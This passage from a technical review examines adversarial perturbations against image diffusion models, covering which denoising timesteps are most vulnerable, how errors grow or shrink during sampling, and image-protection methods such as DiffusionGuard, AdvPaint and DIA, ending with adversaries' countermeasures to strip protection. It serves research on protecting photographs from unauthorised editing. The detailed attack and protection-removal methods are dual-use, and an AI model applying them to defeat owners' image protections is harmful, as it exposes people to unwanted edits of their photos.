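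An image's owner has no access to the initial noise. But some models take an image as a condition, such as the masked photograph in inpainting or the small picture that a super-resolution model enlarges, and this image reaches the denoiser at every step. The attack perturbs the conditioning image c to

maximise E | mean( ε_θ(z_t, t, c + δ) ) | subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η

where the mean runs over all values of the predicted noise and is normally close to zero. In the basic version, PGD draws t uniformly in each iteration.

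AdvDM maximises the denoising loss, which any error in the prediction increases, while the mean fluctuation attack's objective increases only when the whole prediction shifts up or down. Two factors in AdvDM's gradient, the prediction error and √ᾱ_t, weaken it at large t. The mean fluctuation attack's gradient contains neither, so the finding that AdvDM gains little at large t doesn't carry over to this attack.

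A shift in one noise prediction has little effect by itself. Each update uses the predicted noise twice, once to estimate the clean image and once to restore the noise for the next timestep, and the two effects nearly cancel. In a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, a prediction error of 1 at t = 800 changes the next latent by only 0.0045. Kwon and colleagues argued that, because of this cancellation, shifting the predicted noise cannot steer the result.

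*DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, replies that small errors add up when they all point the same way. It compared attacks through the conditioning image with random errors of the same size, drawn afresh at each step. By t = 400, the attack's accumulated error still had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with its original direction, against 0.28 for the random errors. It was also much larger and kept growing. The informative result is that the attack's errors don't cancel, since the random errors partly cancel by construction.

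Errors in a consistent direction add up across steps. By a rough calculation, an attack that keeps every predicted value 0.01 too high through 1,000 deterministic steps shifts each value of the final latent by about 0.15. Timesteps above 800 contribute about two thirds of this shift, and those below 500 about a tenth.

### The step-vulnerability formula

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which timestep to attack, so they estimated the total damage from computing a perturbation at one timestep t and then using the perturbed image throughout sampling. Their estimate has three parts.

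An error at step n is amplified by the factor 1/√ᾱ_n derived above, so a shift of size ξ in the mean becomes ξ/√ᾱ_n. The paper writes this as ξ/ᾱ_n because its ᾱ is the square root of the usual one. The amplification is larger at large t.

The second part, which they call stability, favours small t. They attacked each timestep in turn, measured how far the mean of the predicted noise moved, and fitted a straight line to the normalised results:

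S(t) = 1 − 0.8 · t/T

The fit is close, with an R² of 0.97. S has a confusing name, since a low S means a stable step. An attack at t = 800 moves the mean about 40% as far as one at t = 100. The paper's explanation is that the noise is easier to predict at large t.

Transfer, the third part, describes how well a perturbation computed at one timestep works at another. Yu and colleagues took perturbations computed at many different timesteps, applied each of them at step T, and measured how much the implied clean image changed. Perturbations from nearby timesteps changed it most. They fitted

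τ(d) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( 9.2 · d/T − 2.08 ) )

where d is the distance between the attacked timestep and the affected one. The value is 0.89 at the attacked timestep, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.23T and 0.07 at half the range.

In the usual notation, the vulnerability of timestep t is then

v(t) = ξ · S(t) · Σ_i τ(|t − i|) · (1/√ᾱ_i) · β_i/√(1 − ᾱ_i)

The sum runs over all timesteps i because the perturbed image affects all of them. The last factor is the weight of the predicted noise in the sampling update. The table gives the formula's values for Stable Diffusion's schedule.

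| t | Amplification | S(t) | v(t), relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| 700 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 5.2 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 8.4 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The maximum is broad and lies near t = 730. Yu and colleagues, using other models, put it at about 0.8T. They describe this as "the latter stage of the reverse process", but sampling reaches 0.8T only a fifth of the way through.

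Some choices in the formula are debatable. Yu and colleagues measured transfer only to step T and assumed that elsewhere it depends only on distance. They also apply S at the attacked timestep, although a stable step should resist a perturbation wherever it was computed. Applying S at the affected timestep instead moves the maximum only to about t = 820, so this choice hardly matters. Removing amplification has a much larger effect, leaving the curve almost flat between t = 200 and t = 600, with a maximum near t = 400. The case for attacking large t therefore depends on the assumption that later steps don't correct the error.

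### Attacks on single timesteps

To test the formula, Yu and colleagues attacked one timestep at a time on three models and measured the damage on 1,000 images for each. Two were latent diffusion models, one for inpainting and one for super-resolution, with T = 1,000. The other was SR3, a super-resolution model that works on pixels, with T = 2,000. On all three, the attack did the most damage at timesteps near 0.8T.

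The researchers had fitted stability and transfer on the inpainting model only, so the two super-resolution models are a fair test of whether the pattern carries over. The normalised curves show where each model is most vulnerable, but not how much difference a badly chosen timestep makes. Amplification at 0.8T also depends on the noise schedule, so the formula doesn't predict exactly the same peak for every model.

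In the second experiment, Yu and colleagues perturbed 2,000 photographs of places with a budget of 8/255 and 70 iterations, then had the model fill in masked regions of three sizes. They compared drawing the timestep t uniformly, drawing it with probability proportional to v(t), and always using the most vulnerable timestep. The table gives the FID of the results.

| Attack | Choice of t | Thick mask | Medium mask | Thin mask |
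|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| Encoder attack | – | 17.1 | 20.8 | 19.0 |
| AdvDM | uniform | 18.4 | 20.2 | 15.6 |
| AdvDM | single timestep | 22.9 | 22.8 | 19.8 |
| Mean fluctuation | uniform | 33.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| Mean fluctuation | in proportion to v(t) | 44.9 | 41.8 | 28.2 |
| Mean fluctuation | single timestep | 52.5 | 46.8 | 29.1 |

With thick masks, attacking the single timestep instead of uniformly drawn timesteps raised the FID of the mean fluctuation attack from 33.4 to 52.5. With thin masks the gain was under 3 points, perhaps because the surrounding picture leaves the model less freedom. The objective mattered more than the timestep, since the mean fluctuation attack with uniformly drawn timesteps did far more damage than AdvDM at its single timestep. The filled-in regions also changed colour, often to purple, as expected from a shifted mean.

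The ranking was the same for super-resolution. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where lower means a worse match to the original) was 20.4 without an attack. The mean fluctuation attack lowered it to 17.4 with timesteps drawn uniformly and to 16.3 with the single timestep.

Yu and colleagues conclude from AdvDM's improvement that step vulnerability is an intrinsic property of sampling, regardless of the attack. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because fixing t also removes a source of randomness from the gradients, which can strengthen an attack even when the chosen timestep isn't special. Tests at many individual timesteps resolve this objection for the mean fluctuation attack. For AdvDM, Yu and colleagues compare only one fixed timestep with uniform draws, so another fixed timestep might have worked as well or better.

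Using a single timestep is also an option for owners with little compute. It outperformed the weighted draws in FID after 10 iterations (19.1 vs. 17.9) and after 70 (52.5 vs. 44.9), but the weighted draws were ahead after 1,000 (63.4 vs. 59.2). A perturbation fitted to one timestep is weaker at distant ones, which an attack can also cover given enough iterations. The comparison of averaging and selection in fine-tuning attacks had a similar result.

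### Which errors the sampler corrects

Amplification by 1/√ᾱ_t requires the denoiser not to react to a shift, and whether that is realistic depends on what the shift looks like. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved the problem exactly for Gaussian data and a deterministic sampler. In a direction where the data have variance λ, a shift at timestep t reaches the final image multiplied by

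√( λ / (1 − ᾱ_t + λ ᾱ_t) )

For very large λ this becomes 1/√ᾱ_t, the amplification in the step-vulnerability formula. For λ = 0 it is zero, because the denoiser treats the whole shift as noise and removes it.

A stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, corrects more. Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *On Forgetting and Stability of Score-based Generative models*, prove that such a sampler gradually forgets earlier errors if the data satisfy certain conditions. For Gaussian data, their result gives a factor of

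√ᾱ_t · λ / (1 − ᾱ_t + λ ᾱ_t)

With the usual type of schedule, every shift shrinks when the data have a variance below 1 in every direction. The table below gives both factors for Stable Diffusion's schedule.

| Standard deviation of the data | Sampler | Shift at t = 100 | t = 500 | t = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | deterministic | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | stochastic | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
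| 1 | deterministic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | stochastic | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 10 | deterministic | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | stochastic | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

An error in fine detail at t = 800 almost disappears by the final image, while an error in a direction where pictures vary widely grows more than fourfold. Wang and Vastola use this to explain the familiar observation that noise injected early in sampling changes a picture's layout and noise injected late changes its details.

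A uniform shift is an error of the second kind. Pictures differ a lot in overall brightness, and a shift that is small in each pixel is large when summed over the image. In *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated images vary along cosine patterns of different frequencies. For ADM, a pixel-space model, the standard deviation was 106 along the constant pattern, which sets overall brightness, and 4.3 along a much finer one. With a standard deviation of 106, the Gaussian factor is nearly equal to 1/√ᾱ_t except at the very noisiest timesteps. So Yu and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for the mean shifts their attack produces, but it would be badly wrong for a perturbation that causes errors in fine texture.

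When the photograph around the masked region is intact, the model can roughly estimate from it how bright the missing part should be, so it should correct a wrong mean more strongly than the figures for unconditional variation suggest. The attack partly counteracts this correction because it alters the image the model uses for it and renews the error at each step.

### Perturbations injected during sampling

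Guo and colleagues also tested how the effect of a disturbance depends on when it occurs. They divided 128 stochastic sampling steps into eight windows of 16, numbered from noise to image, and shifted the updates in one window at a time along the same cosine pattern. To make the windows comparable, they gave each disturbance the same "path cost", a measure of how much it changes the distribution of whole sampling runs. An equal path cost allows a larger shift at steps where the sampler adds more fresh noise, so this comparison favours large t more than one using shifts of equal size would.

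In JiT-B, a pixel-space transformer, all four patterns shown had their largest effect in window 1. In ADM, the constant pattern had its largest effect in window 1 and the finer pattern in window 4. In DiT, a latent model, the constant pattern had its largest effect in window 3 and a fine pattern in window 5. If the steps are evenly spaced, windows 3 and 5 cover about t = 625 to 750 and t = 375 to 500.

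The Gaussian factor for stochastic samplers reproduces the ADM result. With the standard deviations of 106 and 4.3 and a standard linear noise schedule, equally penalized disturbances should have their largest effect near t = 970 and t = 560, in windows 1 and 4. The most sensitive timestep can therefore differ by hundreds of steps within one model, depending only on the error's spatial frequency.

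Large disturbances grew less than this kind of linear calculation predicts. In DiT, Guo and colleagues compared the measured effects with predictions for very small shifts. The measured and predicted peaks fell in the same windows, but the measured peak was 37% of the prediction for the constant pattern, 48% for a medium pattern and 88% for a fine one. By analogy, 1/√ᾱ_t may identify the right timesteps for the mean fluctuation attack but overstate how much a large shift grows.

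The size of an error at the step where it arises can be a misleading guide to how much it damages the final image. Guo and colleagues sped up sampling by reusing one noise prediction for eight steps in a row, which causes small errors, and ranked eight such windows by the damage to the final image. An estimate that followed each error through the remaining steps gave nearly the right ranking on four models, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Ranking the windows by the size of the local error gave correlations between −0.90 and 0.50. The lowest was for ADM, where the windows with the largest local errors tended to do the least damage.

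In *DRIFT*, Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied hardware faults by flipping random bits in the computations of DiT and PixArt-alpha, a text-to-image model, and comparing the images with fault-free ones from the same initial noise. Faults early in sampling changed the images much more than late ones. But when the researchers tracked a single pixel value after a fault in the middle of sampling, it jumped away from its normal course and then drifted back towards it. Small errors often disappeared entirely.

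These two findings are compatible. Scattered errors resemble noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove, but a large early error can alter the image's layout, and later steps then fill in details that fit the altered layout. The path of a single pixel can't reveal a change in layout, so it is weak evidence that whole images recover.

Robot controllers that generate movements by denoising differ in which timesteps' disturbances most affect the result. In *Stochastic Diversity Windows* (2026), one controller reduced disturbances from early, high-noise timesteps by several orders of magnitude, so late disturbances mattered most. A second controller also weakened early disturbances strongly, but they still had the largest effect. A third preserved or amplified some of them. *DRIFT* (2026), which studies attacks on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, found that disturbing only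 the first denoising step worked best on average and that disturbing additional steps weakened the attack. Attacks on any one of the first few steps succeeded almost every time, so the main advantage of attacking the first is that the attack can be computed without running any earlier sampling steps.

*When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* (ICML 2026) is the closest test of what happens to adversarial perturbations during denoising. In purification, a diffusion model adds noise to a suspicious image and denoises it again before the image goes to a classifier. The researchers denoised clean and perturbed versions of an image with the same random noise and tracked the difference between them. The difference grew in the early steps and partly shrank near the end.

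The Gaussian solution offers an explanation for why the difference both grows and shrinks during sampling, whereas amplification alone would only explain the growth. Coarse differences grow as sampling proceeds, while the part that the denoiser treats as noise shrinks in proportion to √(1 − ᾱ_t). This factor is still 0.98 at t = 800 and 0.85 at t = 500, but falls to 0.32 at t = 100, so the denoiser removes most of that part late in sampling.

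A change in the final image also becomes detectable later in the noisy latents than in the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. Reichherzer, in *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling*, paired nearly identical initial noises and looked for the earliest point at which two runs showed that they would end in images with different content. This was detectable in the latents only once ᾱ_t had risen to about 0.01, but in the clean-image estimate at about 0.00017. *DADet* likewise reports that above t = 800, attacked and normal runs differ clearly in this estimate while their latents still look alike. A small difference between latents early in sampling therefore does not show that an attack has failed.

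The ICML study then injected perturbations at individual steps. Earlier perturbations tended to change the purified image more than later ones, despite the partial correction at the end. This agrees with the mean fluctuation attack's result that early errors do more harm, but it doesn't confirm a peak at 0.8T, because purification usually starts from a partly noised image and its earliest steps may therefore be at much smaller t. The remaining steps can also correct a single injected perturbation, whereas a perturbed conditioning image disturbs those steps too.

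Finally, the researchers damped the early denoising steps. This consistently changed the balance between preserving clean images and recovering attacked ones, which is further evidence that the early steps strongly influence how much of a perturbation survives.

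## Attacking the first denoising steps in image editing

Sampling begins at t = T, where a perturbation barely changes the denoising loss of an ordinary diffusion model. Two defences against inpainting nevertheless compute their perturbations only at this timestep, and another uses timesteps around 720. This can work because an inpainting model also receives the photograph, without added noise, as a separate input, and because these defences maximise something other than the denoising loss.

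### A noise-free copy of the photograph

In ordinary image-to-image editing with Stable Diffusion, the factor √ᾱ_t reduces a perturbation to 0.07 of its size at t = T. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdvPaint* that an inpainting model receives the latent of the masked photograph, z_src = 𝓔((x + δ) ⊙ M), unchanged at every timestep.

Suppose an attack maximises some function F of the predicted noise. Through the noise-free input, the gradient with respect to the kept pixels is

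(∂𝓔/∂x)ᵀ · (∂ε_θ/∂z_src)ᵀ · ∂F/∂ε_θ

The factor √ᾱ_t no longer appears, and the last factor depends on the objective. If F is the denoising loss, the last factor is twice the prediction error, which is close to zero at t = T. If F is the squared length of the predicted noise, the last factor is twice the prediction, which has a length of about 128 at t = T. An owner can therefore get a usable gradient at T by changing the objective, provided the denoiser's output changes with z_src there.

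Choi and colleagues found that an inpainting model already shows facial features after its first denoising step, when an ordinary text-to-image model has produced only a coarse outline. They attribute this to fine-tuning, in which the loss also covers the unmasked part of the picture, which the model is given as input, so the model learns to copy that part.

A shift in z_src barely changes the denoising loss at the first denoising step. If the model copies z_src into its estimate of the clean latent, a shift of Δ changes the predicted noise by only c_t · Δ, and c_t is 0.07 at t = T.

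### DiffusionGuard

DiffusionGuard, the method of Choi and colleagues, maximises the length of the first noise prediction:

maximise ‖ ε_θ( z_T, T, 𝓔((x + δ) ⊙ M), M, τ(y) ) ‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η

Here z_T is random noise, and y is an empty prompt because the owner can't know what the adversary will type. Each PGD iteration needs one forward and one backward pass through the denoiser, whereas PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack needs several of each.

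Li and colleagues criticised attacks that only increase the magnitude of the predicted noise, because the added noise tends to point along the perturbation and so removes it from the latent. This objection is weaker here because, when inpainting starts from pure noise, z_T contains nothing of the photograph, so the first step has no perturbation to remove.

A perturbation fitted to one mask may fail when the adversary draws another. Choi and colleagues therefore vary the mask during the attack:

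1. Trace the contour of the owner's mask.
2. Move every contour point by a random offset, smoothed so that neighbouring points move together.
3. Put any point that has left the original mask back on the nearest point of the old contour.
4. Fill the new contour to get a slightly smaller mask.

PGD uses a new mask in each iteration. The procedure only shrinks the mask, but when Choi and colleagues enlarged the test masks by 26% on average, edits of images protected with DiffusionGuard still had the lowest similarity to the prompt among the five methods tested.

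Choi and colleagues' benchmark, InpaintGuardBench, contains 42 images: 32 celebrity portraits, 5 animals and 5 objects. Each image has five masks and ten prompts, which makes 2,100 edits. A segmentation model generated one mask per image, and the image's owner uses this "seen" mask to compute the perturbation. The researchers drew the other four by hand, with a circular brush or as simple shapes, and kept them for testing.

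The main score is CLIP directional similarity, which uses a network that represents images and text in the same space. It compares the change from the original image to the edited image with the change from a caption of the original to the prompt. A low value means that the edit did not follow the prompt. All methods had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 90 seconds on the same type of graphics card.

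| Method | Seen mask | Unseen masks |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 24.40 | 24.29 |
| AdvDM | 23.77 | 24.27 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.17 | 23.30 |
| DiffusionGuard | 18.95 | 21.84 |

PhotoGuard loses most of its effect when the mask changes, and DiffusionGuard loses more than half. AdvDM hardly affects this score, although it alters the edited images about as much as DiffusionGuard does. On unseen masks, the PSNR between edits with and without the perturbation was 13.4 for AdvDM and 13.2 for DiffusionGuard. AdvDM evidently makes the model produce a different image that still fits the prompt.

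Human raters agreed with the ranking, though less decisively. They compared the two edits side by side. With the seen mask, they judged the edit of the image protected by DiffusionGuard less successful in 41.9% of cases, and the edit of the image protected by PhotoGuard less successful in 25.0%. With unseen masks, the shares were 39.0% and 22.2%. The remaining cases were ties.

Choi and colleagues also report that DiffusionGuard performs as well in 11 seconds as PhotoGuard does in 90. This holds for unseen masks, where the PSNR was 14.44 for DiffusionGuard after 11 seconds and 14.53 for PhotoGuard after 90, but not for the seen mask. There, DiffusionGuard's PSNR was 14.06 after 11 seconds, compared with PhotoGuard's 12.87, and it needed about 45 seconds to catch up.

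The mask augmentation works much better with DiffusionGuard's loss than with PhotoGuard's. Without it, the two methods have nearly the same directional similarity on unseen masks, 23.02 for DiffusionGuard and 23.30 for PhotoGuard. Augmentation lowers DiffusionGuard's to 21.84, but PhotoGuard's only to 23.14. A plausible reason is that PhotoGuard's iterations are slower, so it completes fewer updates, and therefore uses fewer different masks, in the same 90 seconds.

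### Timestep or loss?

DiffusionGuard's results don't show how much of the gain comes from attacking t = T, because the main ablation changes the loss and the timestep together. Choi and colleagues compared three losses using the same fixed mask. Directional similarity was 19.5 for DiffusionGuard's loss, which uses only timestep T; 21.2 for PhotoGuard's, which runs a chain of steps; and 23.9 for AdvDM's denoising loss, which draws t at random.

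The appendix repeats the comparison with two more methods, but again no test varies only t. A direct test would maximise the length of the predicted noise at, say, t = 300, 500 and 800 and compare the results with those at T. Using AdvDM's loss at T would be less informative, because its gradient there depends on a prediction error close to zero.

The appendix varies the adversary's sampler, which can change the timestep at which sampling starts. With 25, 40, 50 and 75 steps of the same deterministic sampler, DiffusionGuard's directional similarity on the seen mask stayed between 18.9 and 19.1. If the steps are evenly spaced, these samplers all start within about 40 timesteps of T, so the test shows only that the attack tolerates a small mismatch in the starting timestep.

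Another experiment is further evidence that the noise-free input matters. InstructPix2Pix edits a picture according to a written instruction and needs no mask, but it too receives the source image without noise as an additional input. Images protected by DiffusionGuard had a directional similarity of 14.1 after editing, compared with 15.0 for PhotoGuard and 22.2 for AdvDM. Choi and colleagues adapted DiffusionGuard to this model but used AdvDM unmodified, which exaggerates the difference between the two. They give no figure for unprotected images.

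AdvPaint uses timestep T too, but with a different loss. Jeon and colleagues compare the denoiser's attention layers for the original and the perturbed photograph and push them apart. In cross-attention, they change the queries, the only part that comes from the image. In self-attention, which links regions of the image to one another, they change the queries, keys and values:

maximise Σ_l ( ‖ΔQ_cross‖² + ‖ΔQ_self‖² + ‖ΔK_self‖² + ‖ΔV_self‖² )

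The sum runs over the layers l, and each Δ is the difference between the two versions of the photograph. This loss contains no prediction error, so the reason the denoising loss vanishes at T doesn't apply to it.

Jeon and colleagues also consider an adversary who replaces the main object and keeps the background, which removes any perturbation concentrated on the object. They draw a box around the object, enlarge its sides by a factor of 1.2, and compute separate perturbations for the inside and outside, so that either can work alone.

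They tested the method on 100 images with 50 prompts and a perturbation budget of 0.06. They also made three variants by putting older losses into their own procedure and computing them on the inpainting model. The table below includes two of these variants and gives FIDs for masks that follow the object's outline.

| Attack | Object replaced | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 230 | 119 |
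| AdvDM | 232 | 94 |
| Encoder loss, inpainting model | 211 | 128 |
| Denoising loss, inpainting model | 225 | 117 |
| AdvPaint, one perturbation | 346 | 191 |
| AdvPaint, two perturbations | 348 | 219 |

These FIDs compare the edits with the original photographs, so a successful edit raises them too. They rank the attacks clearly, but without a figure for unprotected images they don't measure how much damage each attack does. Most of AdvPaint's lead comes from the attention loss rather than the second perturbation.

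The variant with the denoising loss may be the closest thing to a comparison of losses at one timestep. Jeon and colleagues run PGD only at T, and they call the variants modified versions of AdvPaint, which suggests that the variants also use T, though they don't say so. If they do, the choice of loss at T makes a difference of about 100 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the attention loss would do better or worse at another timestep.

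AdvPaint's perturbation also affects steps other than the one it was fitted to. Jeon and colleagues show its effect in attention maps from steps 10 to 40 of a 50-step run. In one example, the prompt includes a pineapple, but the attention for that word moves away from the masked region, and the model draws nothing there. In another, the model fails to attend to the bear in the kept part of the photograph and paints a second one into the background.

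### How editing strength sets the starting timestep

Most image-to-image tools have a strength setting between 0 and 1. This setting is equivalent to SDEdit's starting time t_0, so sampling starts at about t = strength × T. The table applies this to Stable Diffusion with a 50-step sampler.

| Strength | Starting timestep | Steps run | Share of the perturbation in the starting latent |
|---|---|---|---|
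| 0.3 | 300 | 15 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 25 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 40 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.07 |

In image-to-image editing without a noise-free input, the perturbation enters only once, in the starting latent. The strength setting therefore determines how much of the perturbation enters and how many denoising steps can correct or enlarge it. An attack computed at t = 900 can affect an edit at strength 0.3 only if its perturbation also works at t = 300 and below.

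At high strength, only a small share of the perturbation survives the added noise, and the same is true of the photograph. An edit at strength 0.8 keeps little of the original apart from its layout, so the owner has less to protect. For this kind of editing, attacks at small and middle timesteps are the natural choice.

Inpainting tools also have a strength setting. At strength 1, the region to be filled starts as pure noise. At 0.8, it starts as the original content with noise added up to t = 800. The model still receives the masked photograph without added noise, but a perturbation optimized only at T now has to work at timesteps that were not used in the attack.

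*Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* gives this reason for not attacking T. The paper accepts that timesteps near T are probably best against edits at strength 1, but its method, DDD, draws t from a narrow normal distribution around 720, with a standard deviation of about 6, so that the attacked timesteps lie within the range of every edit at strength 0.8 or above. This is close to the most vulnerable timestep that Yu and colleagues found, about 0.8T, although they found it by estimating how errors grow.

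Using such a narrow range makes sense only if a perturbation fitted to it also works at neighbouring timesteps. As evidence, the paper reports that the denoiser's internal activations are similar across the early part of sampling. It measured this on three examples by how closely the activations at each timestep align with their main direction of variation. This similarity makes it plausible that a perturbation has a similar effect at these timesteps, but the paper doesn't measure how the effect changes between them.

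The transfer curve that Yu and colleagues fitted to their own inpainting attack gives a rough estimate of how much effect a perturbation keeps at other timesteps. By that curve, a perturbation computed at t = 720 keeps about 90% of its full effect at t = 800 and about 40% at T. One computed at T keeps about 60% at t = 800 and almost nothing at t = 300. The curve may differ for other losses, but it suggests that an owner who doesn't know the adversary's strength setting loses some protection at T by computing the perturbation at 720 instead, and gains protection at the middle timesteps.

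DDD disturbs the denoiser's self-attention features in three stages:

1. Find a text embedding that describes the photograph, by minimising the denoising loss on the kept region. During this search, the method replaces each word vector with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary, which keeps the text from overfitting.
2. Run the denoiser with this text on many noise draws near t = 720, and average the features. The average stands for a correct reading of the photograph.
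3. Use PGD to move the features of the perturbed photograph as far as possible from that average.

With a budget of 12/255 and 250 iterations, DDD took under 6 minutes and 16 GB of memory, compared with 19 minutes and 25 GB for PhotoGuard. The test set had 381 pairs of images and prompts, edited at strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID between edits with and without the perturbation was 119 for DDD and 66 for PhotoGuard. On version 2, it was 106 for DDD and 71 for PhotoGuard.

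The CLIP similarity between edit and prompt was 0.258 for unprotected images, 0.244 for images protected with DDD and 0.278 for images protected with PhotoGuard. Edits of the PhotoGuard images therefore matched the prompt better than edits of the unprotected ones. The prompt may have more influence on the edit when the model can't interpret the photograph, so this score can miss a real loss of likeness.

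The paper also reports that PhotoGuard's disruption was weak on some images at strength 0.8, while DDD's was consistent. The only evidence for this is example pictures. The FIDs pool all three strengths, so the benefit of choosing timestep 720 over T remains unmeasured. The ablation varies the text and the target of the features. Replacing the optimised text with an empty prompt lowered the FID on version 1.5 only from 119 to 111. On the timestep, the paper reports only that the attack still works when its centre moves by 10 in either direction.

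### Averaging over the sampling steps

In *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours*, Yam, Guo and Lau (2025) attack many timesteps instead of relying on an attack on one to transfer to the others. They defend against face swapping, in which a model puts the face from one photograph onto the person in another. A face-recognition network turns the source face into an identity vector c, which the denoiser receives at every step. Like z_src in inpainting, c has no noise added to it.

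At each timestep, their deviation loss is the mean squared difference between two noise predictions that share the same noisy latent and differ only in the identity vector:

L_t = mean ( ε_θ(z_t, t, c(x_adv)) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(x)) )²

Here x_adv is the protected photograph. The method averages L_t over several sampling steps. Yam and colleagues had found that backpropagating through the whole sampling process took too much memory and made the gradient vanishingly small. Averaging separate losses avoids backpropagating through every step in sequence, and the perturbation doesn't depend on one particular sampling schedule.

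They describe the resulting gradient as unbiased, but it can be unbiased only for the average deviation across timesteps. That average ignores how later steps enlarge or correct an error. It also measures deviation in the predicted noise, which understates changes at large t, so weighting all timesteps equally may in practice favour small and middle t.

A further loss works without any timestep, by making the recognition network's identity vector for the protected photograph differ from that of the original. If it succeeds, the face-swapping model receives the wrong identity at every step. This resembles an attack on the encoder of a latent diffusion model, and it should depend more on which recognition network the adversary uses than on the noise level. (Yam and colleagues add the perturbation to the photograph's latent and decode the result, so their budget doesn't directly limit the change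 to each pixel.)

### Editing by inversion

Instead of adding random noise to the photograph, some editing methods run a deterministic sampler in reverse, from t = 0 up to T, to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. They then sample from this noise with a changed prompt. The reverse run is called DDIM inversion, after the sampler. Its first denoiser calls are at the smallest timesteps, where the input is almost identical to the photograph, so "the first steps" of such an edit are at the opposite end of the timestep range from those of inpainting.

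Hong, Son and colleagues, in *DIA*, attack this whole path. Their starting point is that the inverted latent has a simple form:

z_T = √ᾱ_T · ( z_0 + Σ_t λ_t · ε_θ(z_t, t + 1) )

The weight λ_t is the increase in √(1 − ᾱ)/√ᾱ from one timestep to the next. If the predictions contained a constant error, timesteps above 800 would contribute about two thirds of the shift in z_T, the same share as in ordinary sampling. But each prediction depends on the earlier latents, so a disturbance at small t can alter every later prediction.

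One version of the attack, DIA-PT, maximises the distance between the inverted latent and the photograph's own latent. The other, DIA-R, inverts the perturbed photograph, samples back to t = 0, and maximises the difference between the reconstruction and the starting image.

Hong and colleagues avoid the memory problem of PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack by running the denoising path once and storing only the latents. They then work backwards through the path, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying its derivative into the accumulated gradient. This keeps memory use close to that of a single step but requires more computation. They used paths of 10 steps and 20 PGD iterations with a budget of 0.05.

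They tested the perturbations on 700 images with nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. The table shows the CLIP similarity between edit and prompt for five of these combinations, where lower similarity means more disruption. "PhotoGuard" in the table refers to the encoder attack.

| Inversion and editing method | None | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
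| DDIM, plain sampling | 25.7 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| DDIM, MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Negative-prompt inversion, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| DDIM, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Direct inversion, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 26.3 |

DIA does much better than the older attacks when the editing method is MasaCtrl, on which Yang and colleagues had found that a loss-based perturbation had almost no effect. No attack lowers the score in the last two rows. Hong and colleagues explain that these combinations fail to preserve the photograph's content even without a perturbation. With plain DDIM sampling, PID, an encoder attack that doesn't use any timestep, reached 21.2, lower than either version of DIA.

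DIA's advantage over AdvDM comes only partly from the choice of timesteps. AdvDM ran for 60 iterations with one denoiser gradient each, and DIA-PT ran for 20 iterations with ten each, so DIA-PT used more than three times as many gradients in total. Unlike AdvDM, DIA also optimises the same chain of steps that the adversary later runs. Hong and colleagues suspect that AdvDM's results vary from image to image because it draws timesteps at random, and each covers only part of that chain.

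All the attacks became weaker when the adversary used more sampling steps, in tests with 20, 50 and 1,000, though both versions of DIA remained the most effective. Hong and colleagues reason that each step then makes a smaller change, which leaves later steps more room to repair it. DiffusionGuard weakened only slightly between 25 and 75 steps, as its directional similarity hardly changed on the seen mask and rose from 21.3 to 22.1 on unseen masks. That range of steps is much narrower, but a smaller decline would also be expected because an inpainting model receives the perturbed photograph again at every step, whereas the perturbation enters only once, at the start, in inversion.

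## Countermeasures that exploit the timestep pattern

An adversary who fine-tunes a model can choose which timesteps to train on. If a perturbation has most of its effect at small and middle t, as the loss curves of Styborski and colleagues suggest, training only at large t should avoid most of that effect. An adversary can also clean the image before training, for example by adding noise up to some timestep and then removing it. These countermeasures also test the timestep explanation, because they should fail against any perturbation that also acts at large t.

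### Safe-Zone Training

Styborski and colleagues turned their measurements into a method for textual inversion called Safe-Zone Training. It compresses the training images as JPEGs, draws t only from the upper part of the range, and counts the denoising loss only in the region that shows the object:

minimise E ‖ M ⊙ ( ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − ε ) ‖², with t drawn uniformly from t_min to T

The mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and z_t comes from the compressed image.

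The method and its parts were tested with Stable Diffusion 1.5 against six attacks on CustomConcept101, a standard image collection for fine-tuning research. The table gives the DINOv2 similarity between the generated pictures and the clean originals. A higher score means the model learned the object better.

| Training images | Ordinary training | t ≥ 600 | Mask | JPEG | JPEG, t ≥ 600 | JPEG, mask | Full method |
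|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
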